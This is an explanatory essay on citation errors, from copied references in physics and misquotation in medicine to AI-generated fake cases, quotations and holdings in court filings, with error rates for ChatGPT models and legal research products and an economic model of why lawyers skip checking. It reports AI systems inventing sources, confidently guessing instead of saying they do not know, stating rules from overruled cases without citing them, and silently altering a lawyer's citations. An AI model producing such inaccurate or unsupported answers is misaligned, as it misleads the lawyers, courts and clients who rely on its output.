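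The same calculation for twelve well-known physics papers gave figures between 11% and 58%. Simulations that assumed the same rate for all twelve papers estimated that rate at 18%, and very probably below 34%. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that scientists copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

Critics raised several objections, most of which make little difference to the result. Some misprints are easier to make than others, but a single misprint would have to account for about 40% of all errors to appear 78 times by chance. Some authors repeated their own mistakes, and allowing for that raises the estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the supposed misprints, 16 were correct in the original articles.

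The bigger difficulty is that the method detects copied references, which doesn't show whether the person citing a paper had read it. They define a "reader" as someone who took the reference from the original or another trusted source, such as a well-used database, and they admit that they can't rigorously prove that people who copied a reference had not read the paper. They argue that before the internet, someone with the original at hand could type out the reference as easily as copy it. That is reasonable, but a physicist who had read the paper in a library years earlier might still copy the reference from whatever was on her desk. Copying didn't rule out reading in *Andre* either, since the judge had certainly read the brief that was copied.

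So the misprints are good evidence that scientists copied most references to these papers, but weaker evidence that they had not read them. The figures also don't apply equally to obscure papers, which people are more likely to find directly. For a paper with ten citations, the model predicts about four readers.

A smaller study that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe comes closer to showing substitution, because it traced words instead of page numbers. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from the philosopher Ortega. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Anyone who had compared the quotation with Ortega's book could have corrected it.

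Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked whether cited papers supported the claims they were cited for. Across 32,074 claims, they estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, usually meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one early example, authors stated that a type of memory was intact in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, but their sources did not mention the syndrome. In a minor error from the same study, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" was cited as 42 patients.

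The rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a higher rate, 25.4%, but the difference comes from a change in method. The new analysis accounts for authors often citing the same reference several times, and it gives 17.0% for the older studies. A further study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, so the range matters more than the exact average.

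Authors make these errors for many reasons besides not reading the source. They misunderstand papers, or revise a sentence and forget to update the reference. But 5.3% of the citations were secondary, meaning that the cited paper was itself reporting someone else's finding. These studies checked claims published between 1984 and 2022, so the estimates almost entirely describe medical writing from before chatbots.

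### Comparison with an AI answer

| Text | Who wrote it | Is the source known to exist? | Do many users share an error? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headnote | A reporter or editor | Yes, the judgment is below it | Yes, everyone who uses that report | The reporter or publisher |
| Party's draft or brief | Lawyers for one side or an interest group | Usually, but some data are not public | Only if a judge adopts it | The lawyers, and the judge who adopts it |
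| Copied reference | An earlier author | Usually, even if the details are wrong | Yes, as others copy it | The author who copies it |
| AI answer | No person; a program generated it | No | Sometimes | The person who uses it |

Knowing who wrote a text helps a reader assess it. A judge who receives a draft from the winning side knows which side it probably favours. A wrong AI answer may favour either side, and perhaps no one has read the source it describes.

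The largest difference is that the source an AI cites may not exist. A lawyer who doubted Davis's headnote could read the opinion printed below it, but when Schwartz doubted *Varghese*, there was no judgment for him to read. Invented references are not entirely new, however. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary".

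An error that many people copy can do more damage than one seen by a single reader, as *Santa Clara* shows, but it is also easier to find and correct for everyone. Simkin and Roychowdhury could detect copying only because so many people had repeated the same misprints. A chatbot may invent a case for a single user, so no earlier reader has had a chance to notice the error. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI systems that depend on the written record may also repeat its misquotations.

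People don't always answer for their summaries either. When readers complained about a syllabus, Wagner took the complaint to the chambers of the justice who had written the opinion, but the Court had no procedure for correcting a possible misstatement of law in an 1886 syllabus. The justices whose opinions contained the seven errors declined to discuss them with ProPublica. Still, someone had put their name to each of those texts before anyone else relied on it, whereas the first person to put their name to an AI answer is the professional who uses it.

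## How AI systems produce wrong citations and how often

A chatbot with no search tool predicts a citation piece by piece, like the rest of its text. Its training text included many court decisions, so it has learned what an American legal citation looks like. Liu and colleagues give the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), where the second page number, 767, is the page that supports the lawyer's point, and the parentheses give the court and year.

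If someone asks a model for an appeals court decision about an airline and a bankruptcy, it might begin with a surname, "v." and the name of an airline. A volume number is likely to come next, then "F.3d", then a page number. The model can produce this order from learned patterns, but those patterns are a poor guide to the numbers because a case's volume and page depend only on where the publisher printed it. The model can get the numbers right only if it has learned them for that particular case, or by luck.

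Models have learned many facts about court cases. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only a case's citation and asked which of five holdings (rulings on a point of law) came from that case. The strongest models were right about 75% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Models are less reliable on obscure cases, which may rarely appear in their training text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that a model asked for the year of such a case could give a realistic but wrong date.

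A false citation looks as well formed and specific as a true one because the model has learned the format from many examples and can reproduce it whether or not it has learned the facts.

A model could also answer that it doesn't know of a suitable case. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models so often guess instead because training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. For a lawyer, a wrong guess can do more harm than an "I don't know", which only means more research, because the guess can end up in a court filing.

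### Searching a database first

Most legal research products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a document collection and puts the best matches into an AI model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer from both. The search may use keywords, or it may convert the question and the documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings.

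Magesh and colleagues compare answering from retrieved documents to an open-book exam. The model can copy a case's name and page number from the documents, so it has less need to reconstruct them from training. But it still predicts the answer, which can depart from the documents. The search can also find the wrong documents. The three products Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 made both kinds of error.

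Sometimes the search found the wrong document. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. They also asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by another judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther.

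Better word matching would not fix every search, because some questions require legal analysis before a tool can search for the right material. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, was asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

In other answers the system found the right document but misread it. Judgments contain many statements that the court does not adopt, such as the parties' arguments and the rulings of lower courts. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described a court as recognising that players owned the digital content they created in the game Second Life, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In another answer, it presented a ruling that the Supreme Court of Alaska had reversed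 as that court's own.

Reliance on outdated law is harder to notice. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey*. *Reynolds* was real and had not been overruled, so a lawyer who checked only its status would have seen a reassuring symbol. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool was suppressing citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which left users with no source to open for the claims most likely to be false.

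### Five kinds of wrong citation

Liu and colleagues sort the errors in real court filings into five types. The list below runs from the easiest to the hardest to find for someone with a complete legal database.

One search can show that a cited case does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* (2025), a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not correspond to any case.

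In a name mismatch, the citation number leads to a different case from the one named. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025) cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

A checker can find a wrong page number only by opening the case in a copy that shows the original pages. Liu and colleagues illustrate this type with a filing from *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), but the lawyer in that case had left the page numbers out rather than getting them wrong. They also found real examples in briefs from before ChatGPT, including one in *Gametek v. Zynga* that cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68. People make this mistake without AI, and it is usually the least harmful of the five types.

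Detecting a misquotation requires searching the whole text of the source. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025) attributed a quotation about courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision. *Chambers* is about that power, so the quotation sounds right, but the quoted words are not in it.

A misrepresented holding is the hardest citation error to find, because the checker has to read and understand the case. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that people who sue for defamation must show exactly what the statements said and where they came from. The case is real, but it contains no such ruling. Sometimes the cited case contradicts the claim. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a brief that cited *United States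 v. Alvarez* as holding that the First Amendment does not protect knowing falsehoods. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected.

Other misrepresentations are only slightly too broad. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule sets that deadline for most civil cases but allows 60 days when the federal government is a party. A reader who opened the rule might well stop at "30 days" and miss the exception.

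The order of difficulty is different for software. When Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers, wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, because free copies of judgments often lack the original pagination.

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), LexisNexis is introducing warnings that use nearly the same categories, but without one for wrong pages. Neither list includes outdated authority, even though a citation to an overruled case can have the right name, page, quotation and holding and still mislead a court about the current law. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal AI systems that work through several steps, comes closer, with separate categories for confusing the rank of sources and for leaving out exceptions to a rule.

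### How often ChatGPT models invented cases

Liu and colleagues also measured how often AI models produce the first two types of error. They tested eight models, each the default for free ChatGPT users at some point, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers collected real filings with hallucinated citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection, with relevant cases, on behalf of a plaintiff who says she cannot afford the court fees. The models all received the same 92 prompts and together produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American judgments.

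About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). Newer models were therefore much better than GPT-3.5, but they did not improve steadily. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 models, so all of these rates are for older models.

Even a low rate matters when a document has many citations. If each citation has the same chance *r* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* citations has at least one false citation is

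$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. With twenty citations, the chances are 22% and 74%. Errors probably cluster in practice, so more documents would have no false citations and others would have several.

Newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less familiar cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other cases, a number typical of landmark decisions. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. A wider choice of cases may produce arguments that fit the facts better, but the user has more to look up and is less likely to recognise the cases. Free databases are also incomplete. Searches of CourtListener missed about a tenth of the citations in the human-written briefs that Liu and colleagues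 collected, so a failed search there doesn't prove that a case is fake. Unfamiliar cases can't be the whole reason for GPT-5.1's higher error rate, because GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases and had the lowest error rates.

The measure counts a citation as false only if the case does not exist or the name and number don't match. It counts a real case as correct even if the quotation is invented or the case held the opposite of what it is cited for. The true error rates must therefore be higher, by an unknown amount. But the prompts came from filings in which AI had already produced errors, so they may be harder than ordinary requests. The test also covered only one company's free models.

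### Legal research products in 2024

Legal publishers promised that their AI tools would be more reliable than chatbots. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made similar claims. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 legal questions, registered in advance so that they couldn't choose ones that made the products look bad. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May. The tests date from the GPT-4 period, and the Westlaw product appears to have relied on that model.

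An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. The last three columns show how often each cause contributed to a product's hallucinated answers. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Inapplicable authority | Reasoning error |
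|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a search tool, so retrieval helped. But the Westlaw product often found relevant documents and misread them, which a better search would not fix. The researchers could only infer the causes of the errors, because they could see which documents each product retrieved but not which passages the model received.

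These rates can't be compared with those for ChatGPT models, because Liu and colleagues counted false citations and Magesh and colleagues counted answers with any error. Longer answers had more room for an error, which partly explains Westlaw's high rate, since its answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI matched the lowest rate largely because it gave so few complete answers. The questions were also deliberately difficult. Some concerned recent changes in the law, and others rested on a false premise. The researchers say the results do not estimate how often the products fail in everyday use.

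The kind of error matters as much as the rate. Magesh and colleagues tabulate 20 sample errors from the three products, and none is an invented case. LexisNexis's promise could be true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents, but those documents did not necessarily support the answer.

The products have changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August.

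### Newer models and products

By mid-2025, AI tools could answer most ordinary legal research questions correctly. *VLAIR*, a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, used 200 questions from large American law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers who worked without generative AI scored lower than all four. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment, it reported this but still answered from its training, and these answers often earned partial credit.

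Vals AI's results may make legal AI tools look better than they are, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis is in the published results.

Harder questions still produce many errors, even with a search tool. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations with follow-up questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Outside programming, a claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 60% without web search and 30% with it. These figures combine all four fields, and the questions were designed to require niche information, so they are not error rates for legal work. But searching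 reduced unsupported claims less than one might expect. Even the strongest models often cited a suitable source and then added details that were not in it.

Giving the model the right texts doesn't remove the problem either. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight passages for each of 185 legal questions. An answer passed only if it was right and every citation led to one of those passages. GPT-5.4 passed on 77% of questions with a structured prompt and 80% with the researchers' own system. The failures include wrong answers and badly formatted citations, so not all of them are invented sources. An answer can also pass even if a cited passage doesn't support the claim attached to it. In one contract question, a smaller model cited an existing clause about sharing revenue for a claim about intellectual property.

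Demir's October 2026 study tests models' tendency to guess. The models read a passage from a judgment that cites another case, then chose the cited case's holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with one from a different case, so the right choice was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 38% of those items, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 86%.

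These are small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and choosing from a list is different from writing a brief. The flagship models of late 2026 may well do better. More caution can also make a model miss correct holdings. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was listed.

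Current legal AI products can still produce false quotations. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer, Steven Howe, had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and Howe then worked on the main brief for six hours. All three authorities that the court questioned were real, but the quotations from them were not. The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority, so it was unlikely that the quotations had simply been attributed to the wrong source.

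The briefs also misstated two holdings. They said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. They cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded being a supervisor. Howe admitted that the AI had generated the errors and that he had not checked the draft properly.

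One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, but it fits the wider pattern. Newer systems invent fewer cases than GPT-3.5 did but still misread real ones. Demir reports that in October 2026 a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

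## Why checking is skipped: time, cost and the odds of being caught

Steven Howe spent six hours on the brief CoCounsel had drafted for him in *Farris*, but he did not properly check its quotations. Finding a quotation in a judgment usually takes a few minutes. A simple economic model, which treats each check as a decision with a cost and an expected benefit, partly explains why professionals skip such checks.

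### Checking as a decision

A self-interested professional checks a citation when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the citation is wrong, and *d* is the chance that someone detects a wrong citation. *L* is the professional's loss if the error is detected, including any fine, unpaid work and lost clients. The cost of checking, *c*, is mostly time. The left side is the average loss from leaving the citation unchecked.

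The inequality describes only incentives. A lawyer has a duty to read a case before citing it, even when the effort of checking outweighs the benefit to her.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) applies a condition of the same form to people who judge others' work, such as journal reviewers. They inspect work closely only if the benefit of telling expert work from easily produced imitation, multiplied by the reliability of the inspection, at least equals the cost of inspection.

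In this illustrative example, *L* is $10,000, *d* is 0.5, and *c* is $50, the cost of ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The values of *p* are the lowest and the most recent rates of false citations that Liu and colleagues measured in ChatGPT models.

| Chance of error (*p*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Expected loss | Is a $50 check worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% | 0.5 | about $62 | Just |
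| 6.57% | 0.5 | about $329 | Clearly |
| 1.23% | 0.2 | about $25 | No |

Checking breaks even when the error rate *p* equals *c*/(*dL*), which is 1% if *d* is 0.5 and 2.5% if *d* is 0.2. A more accurate tool therefore weakens the incentive to check. Cutting the error rate from 6.57% to 1.23% reduces the expected loss by about four-fifths, but *c* stays the same.

### Realistic values

A loss of $10,000 is high if it counts only the fine. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Later offenders have had to pay thousands more. But the fine may be the smallest part of the loss. A lawyer in Hawaii who was fined $100 told the news site 404 Media that a local article about the fine had hurt business, and that an opposing lawyer had brought it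 up in court.

Some lawyers skip checks despite the risk of sanctions, which Cao thinks are severe enough to keep lawyers checking. Jennifer Elrod, chief judge of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" (Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). But a growing number of cases doesn't show that most lawyers skip checks, because more lawyers now use AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year.

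The cost of checking depends on which databases are available. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and at that price checking is not worth the money in the case shown in the first row of the table. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, and a Canadian tribunal remarked that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

The time a check takes also depends on what the lawyer is checking. It may take two minutes to confirm that a case exists and half an hour to confirm that it supports the argument. An opponent would need the same half hour to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. A self-interested lawyer would therefore often confirm only that the case exists.

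Jason Greaves did slightly more than that. He used Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion in a lawsuit over federal layoffs, then looked at the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). He did not check the quotations, and some were invented. Elrod observes that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases, but better tools could produce the same shift even if checking habits stayed the same.

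The chance of detection, *d*, is the hardest value to estimate, but it is certainly below 100%. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over AI fabrications in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. The other side seems to have learned of them only when the court raised them, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the magazine that lawyers may once have checked an opponent's citations only if they looked odd or supported an unusual point. AI fabrications often look normal. The court refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not reported the fakes. Decisions like that give opponents a reason to check, which should raise *d*.

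### Why clean spot checks mislead

A lawyer with a 30-citation brief might check a few and trust the rest if those are fine. If errors are independent, the brief has about a 31% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lower error rate and an 87% chance at the higher one. A lawyer who checked five of the 30 would find nothing wrong 94% of the time at the lower rate and 71% of the time at the higher one. After five clean checks, the chance that at least one of the other 25 citations is fabricated is still 27% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one.

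The problem gets worse as clean results accumulate. Suppose the lawyer checks five citations in each of ten such briefs. At an error rate of 1.23%, she has a 54% chance of finding no errors in the 50 checks, although the ten briefs contain 3.7 false citations on average. If she found none, she would probably conclude that the tool is reliable and stop checking. Almost 99% of its citations are indeed real, but her next brief would still have a 31% chance of containing a fabrication.

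Fifty checks are too few to establish whether a tool is safe to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 1% break-even point, she would need about 300 checks in a row without an error. The tool might well change before she finished. Williams points out that a model's performance can shift while its name and version stay the same.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes the account a Washington, D.C. lawyer gave to a court. After twenty years with Westlaw, the lawyer had started using LexisNexis's Protégé and "never had a problem". The lawyer ignored its warning to double-check citations and filed a brief citing a case that did not exist. The account also mentions two AI editing programs, so it is unclear which tool introduced the errors, but the lawyer had evidently stopped checking after months without trouble.

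American Bar Association guidance, *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on" a tool's results. Williams objects that such tests are usually small and private, and that success at one task may not carry over to another. A lawyer might test a tool by having it summarise short documents, then use it to draft arguments from long ones. Nobody publishes error rates for each task, so she cannot know how much riskier the second use is.

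### Losses that fall on other people

The inequality includes only the lawyer's own loss. An unchecked citation also harms other people, whether or not anyone sanctions the person who filed it.

Opponents are the first to pay for false citations. In a dispute involving IBSpot.com, the other side's lawyers gave the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania an account of the fees they had run up answering a motion that contained false citations. Judges and their clerks also lose time. Dunst complained that five fake cases had forced him to survey the law on AI misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

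Clients can lose more than money. Joan Pablo Torres Campos was seeking shared custody of a dog when his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases. His own lawyer didn't notice they were fake and included them in a proposed court order. An appeals court agreed that the trial court should not have relied on the cases, but held that Torres Campos had forfeited the argument because of his lawyer's failure.

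For everyone taken together, a check is worthwhile when

$$p \times H > c$$

where *H* is the average total harm from a wrong citation. Detection drops out because a fabrication that nobody notices can do as much harm as one that somebody does, or more. If *H* were also $10,000, a check at the lower error rate would be worth $123 to everyone together. It would be worth only $25 to a lawyer with a one-in-five chance of getting caught.

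Many wrong citations do less harm than that. One lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that his errors had done limited damage because existing law supported his points. That may be true of citations for uncontroversial rules, but nobody can tell which errors are harmless without looking up the law.

### The verification-value paradox

Checking also takes back some of the time that made AI attractive. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that it will often take back nearly all of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

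1. Generative AI has no built-in connection to the facts, so any output may be false.
2. Its workings are opaque. Users see a question and an answer but not how the system got from one to the other, so they can't identify the bad answers by inspecting the reasoning.
3. Lawyers have to be honest and must not mislead the court, so they have to stand by the accuracy of everything they produce.
4. Lawyers must therefore verify AI output themselves. Automated checking doesn't remove this burden, because the checker may have the same two flaws.
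5. The net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, and more important work needs more verification.
6. In legal practice, the net value will therefore often be negligible.

*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) calls this a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

The first four steps make a good case that lawyers must check AI output, but the conclusion also depends on how long checking takes, which those steps don't establish. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data comparing the time needed to verify AI research and other research. It adds that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one.

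LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example that supports Yuvaraj. An AI system does research that would take a person ten hours and returns an answer with 25 citations. Checking that each case exists and supports the claim it is cited for could take eight hours or more.

That is about 19 minutes per citation, which is plausible. But eight hours is still less than ten, and the comparison is probably unfair to AI. A lawyer researching by hand would also have to read the cases before citing them, so the ten hours should already include much of the eight. Only the extra work, such as hunting for cases that don't exist, counts against AI.

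A lawyer who commented on the Slaw article stressed this extra work. Someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may search for a long time before giving up, whereas textbooks and citation indexes lead to real cases. The extra work is real but probably modest. At the two error rates used above, a 30-citation brief would contain 0.4 or 2 false citations on average. If each took an hour to rule out, they would add about 22 minutes or two hours.

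The Slaw article also claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite, because they copy citations from old templates or rely on headnotes. The lawyer who replied had not seen this in more than thirty years of practice. If the claim is right, these litigators were already skipping a duty they find burdensome before AI, and could do so fairly safely because the cases in their templates existed.

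Omissions are a better argument for the paradox. As Williams points out, a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in an AI answer indicates that it has left out the most important case. The lawyer can find out only by redoing the research. When completeness matters, checking could take about as long as the original task, so AI would save almost no time.

Other tasks are quick to check. A lawyer can ask AI where in a 500-page transcript a witness mentioned a date, then open that page. Or she can ask for possible cases and read the promising ones, which she would have to do anyway. One option Williams lists for when full verification takes a lot of work is to split up the task and use AI only for the parts the lawyer can check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little work to verify, from core legal work, which takes a lot.

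But a task can look safer than it is. One Texas lawyer pasted a finished draft into a ChatGPT legal tool to improve the writing. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* reports that he told the court the tool had altered some of his citations and added others. Comparing the two versions would have revealed the changes, but someone who asks for better prose may not think to check the citations again.

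The paradox is therefore plausible for thorough legal research but weak as a general claim about legal work. Timed trials of lawyers with and without AI are a better test than either side's arguments. A lawyer who skips verification keeps all the time that AI saved, at least until someone notices an error.

### What lawyers told the courts

In 2025, 404 Media collected court records from dozens of cases in which lawyers explained or apologised for errors caused by AI. Most of the explanations it published concern cost, belief or supervision.

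| Kind of explanation | Examples | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Short deadline, illness, bereavement, internet failure | Raises *c* |
| Belief | Not knowing that AI fabricates, trust in a legal brand | Lowers the *p* that the lawyer assumes |
| Supervision | A paralegal, clerk or hired lawyer wrote the draft | Separates the person who did the research from the person who bears *L* |

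A Michigan lawyer said his firm's internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline, while staff were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits. A New York lawyer who reviewed a clerk's draft without checking the citations thought the main reason was her husband's recent death. Sandy Seth, a patent lawyer, was caring for two dying relatives, which "weighed heavily on my time", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*. In a declaration in *Lexos Media IP LLC v Overstock.com Inc. Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), the brief's main author called adding AI-generated citations an "unprecedented shortcut".

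These accounts fit the inequality well, since ten minutes are harder to spare on the night of a deadline than in an ordinary week. But lawyers had deadlines and family crises before AI. A lawyer who ran out of time then would probably have cited fewer cases. Now a lawyer who is short of time can use AI to fill a brief with citations in seconds, but still has no time to read the cases.

The lawyer in *Noland* said he had not checked the AI's quotations because he didn't know that generative AI often invents legal sources. Restrepo and colleagues found the same claim repeatedly in the early sanctions cases. Someone who believes that the error rate *p* is zero has no reason to check, however large the fine. To include these lawyers, the model has to use the error rate a person *believes* in. That makes the model harder to test, because almost any skipped check fits the inequality if the lawyer's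 belief can take any value.

404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer who was working without pay hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief, then filed it without reviewing the authorities it cited. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer's credentials and "prior performance". In the IBSpot.com case, the lawyer admitted she had been wrong to rely on the draft and fired her firm's junior attorney.

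Delegation weakens the incentive to check for both the drafter and the signer. The person who drafts the brief may expect the signer to check it and usually won't pay the fine, while the signer assumes that a trusted colleague has already checked. A written rule doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. A Texas lawyer tried a more practical remedy after his law clerk's AI draft caused trouble. His staff must now give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage highlighted, which makes each check less work for him.

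Many explanations fit more than one row. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline, which led him to have a paralegal write the brief and left him no time to review it carefully.

### How far to trust the explanations

Lawyers give these explanations while a judge is deciding how to punish them, so the explanations are self-serving evidence. Judges have not accepted all of the ones they investigated.

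In *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc.* (2025), Laci Hamilton, one of the lawyers in 404 Media's collection, blamed an AI-assisted version of Westlaw for three bad citations. Judge Susie Morgan of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana asked for the research history, and the citations were not in it. Under oath, Hamilton agreed that Westlaw had not generated them. She had "assumed" it had, because she did all her research there. The citations had come in an email from another lawyer at her firm, so the error was a failure to check a colleague's work rather than misplaced trust in Westlaw. Morgan fined her $1,000, partly for misrepresenting where the citations came from.

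The Texas lawyer whose writing tool changed his citations had also blamed a Westlaw product at first. In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and named several legal databases. The judges checked the case summaries in three of them and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that AI had written much or all of her brief and ordered her to pay $2,500. She might have avoided the penalty by admitting the AI use at the start, according to Legal Newsline.

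Lawyers' explanations also change with what judges will accept. In 2023, a lawyer who pleaded ignorance of hallucinations could hope for some sympathy. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, it was "certainly no longer so". Lawyers may therefore stop giving that explanation even if it is still true for some of them.

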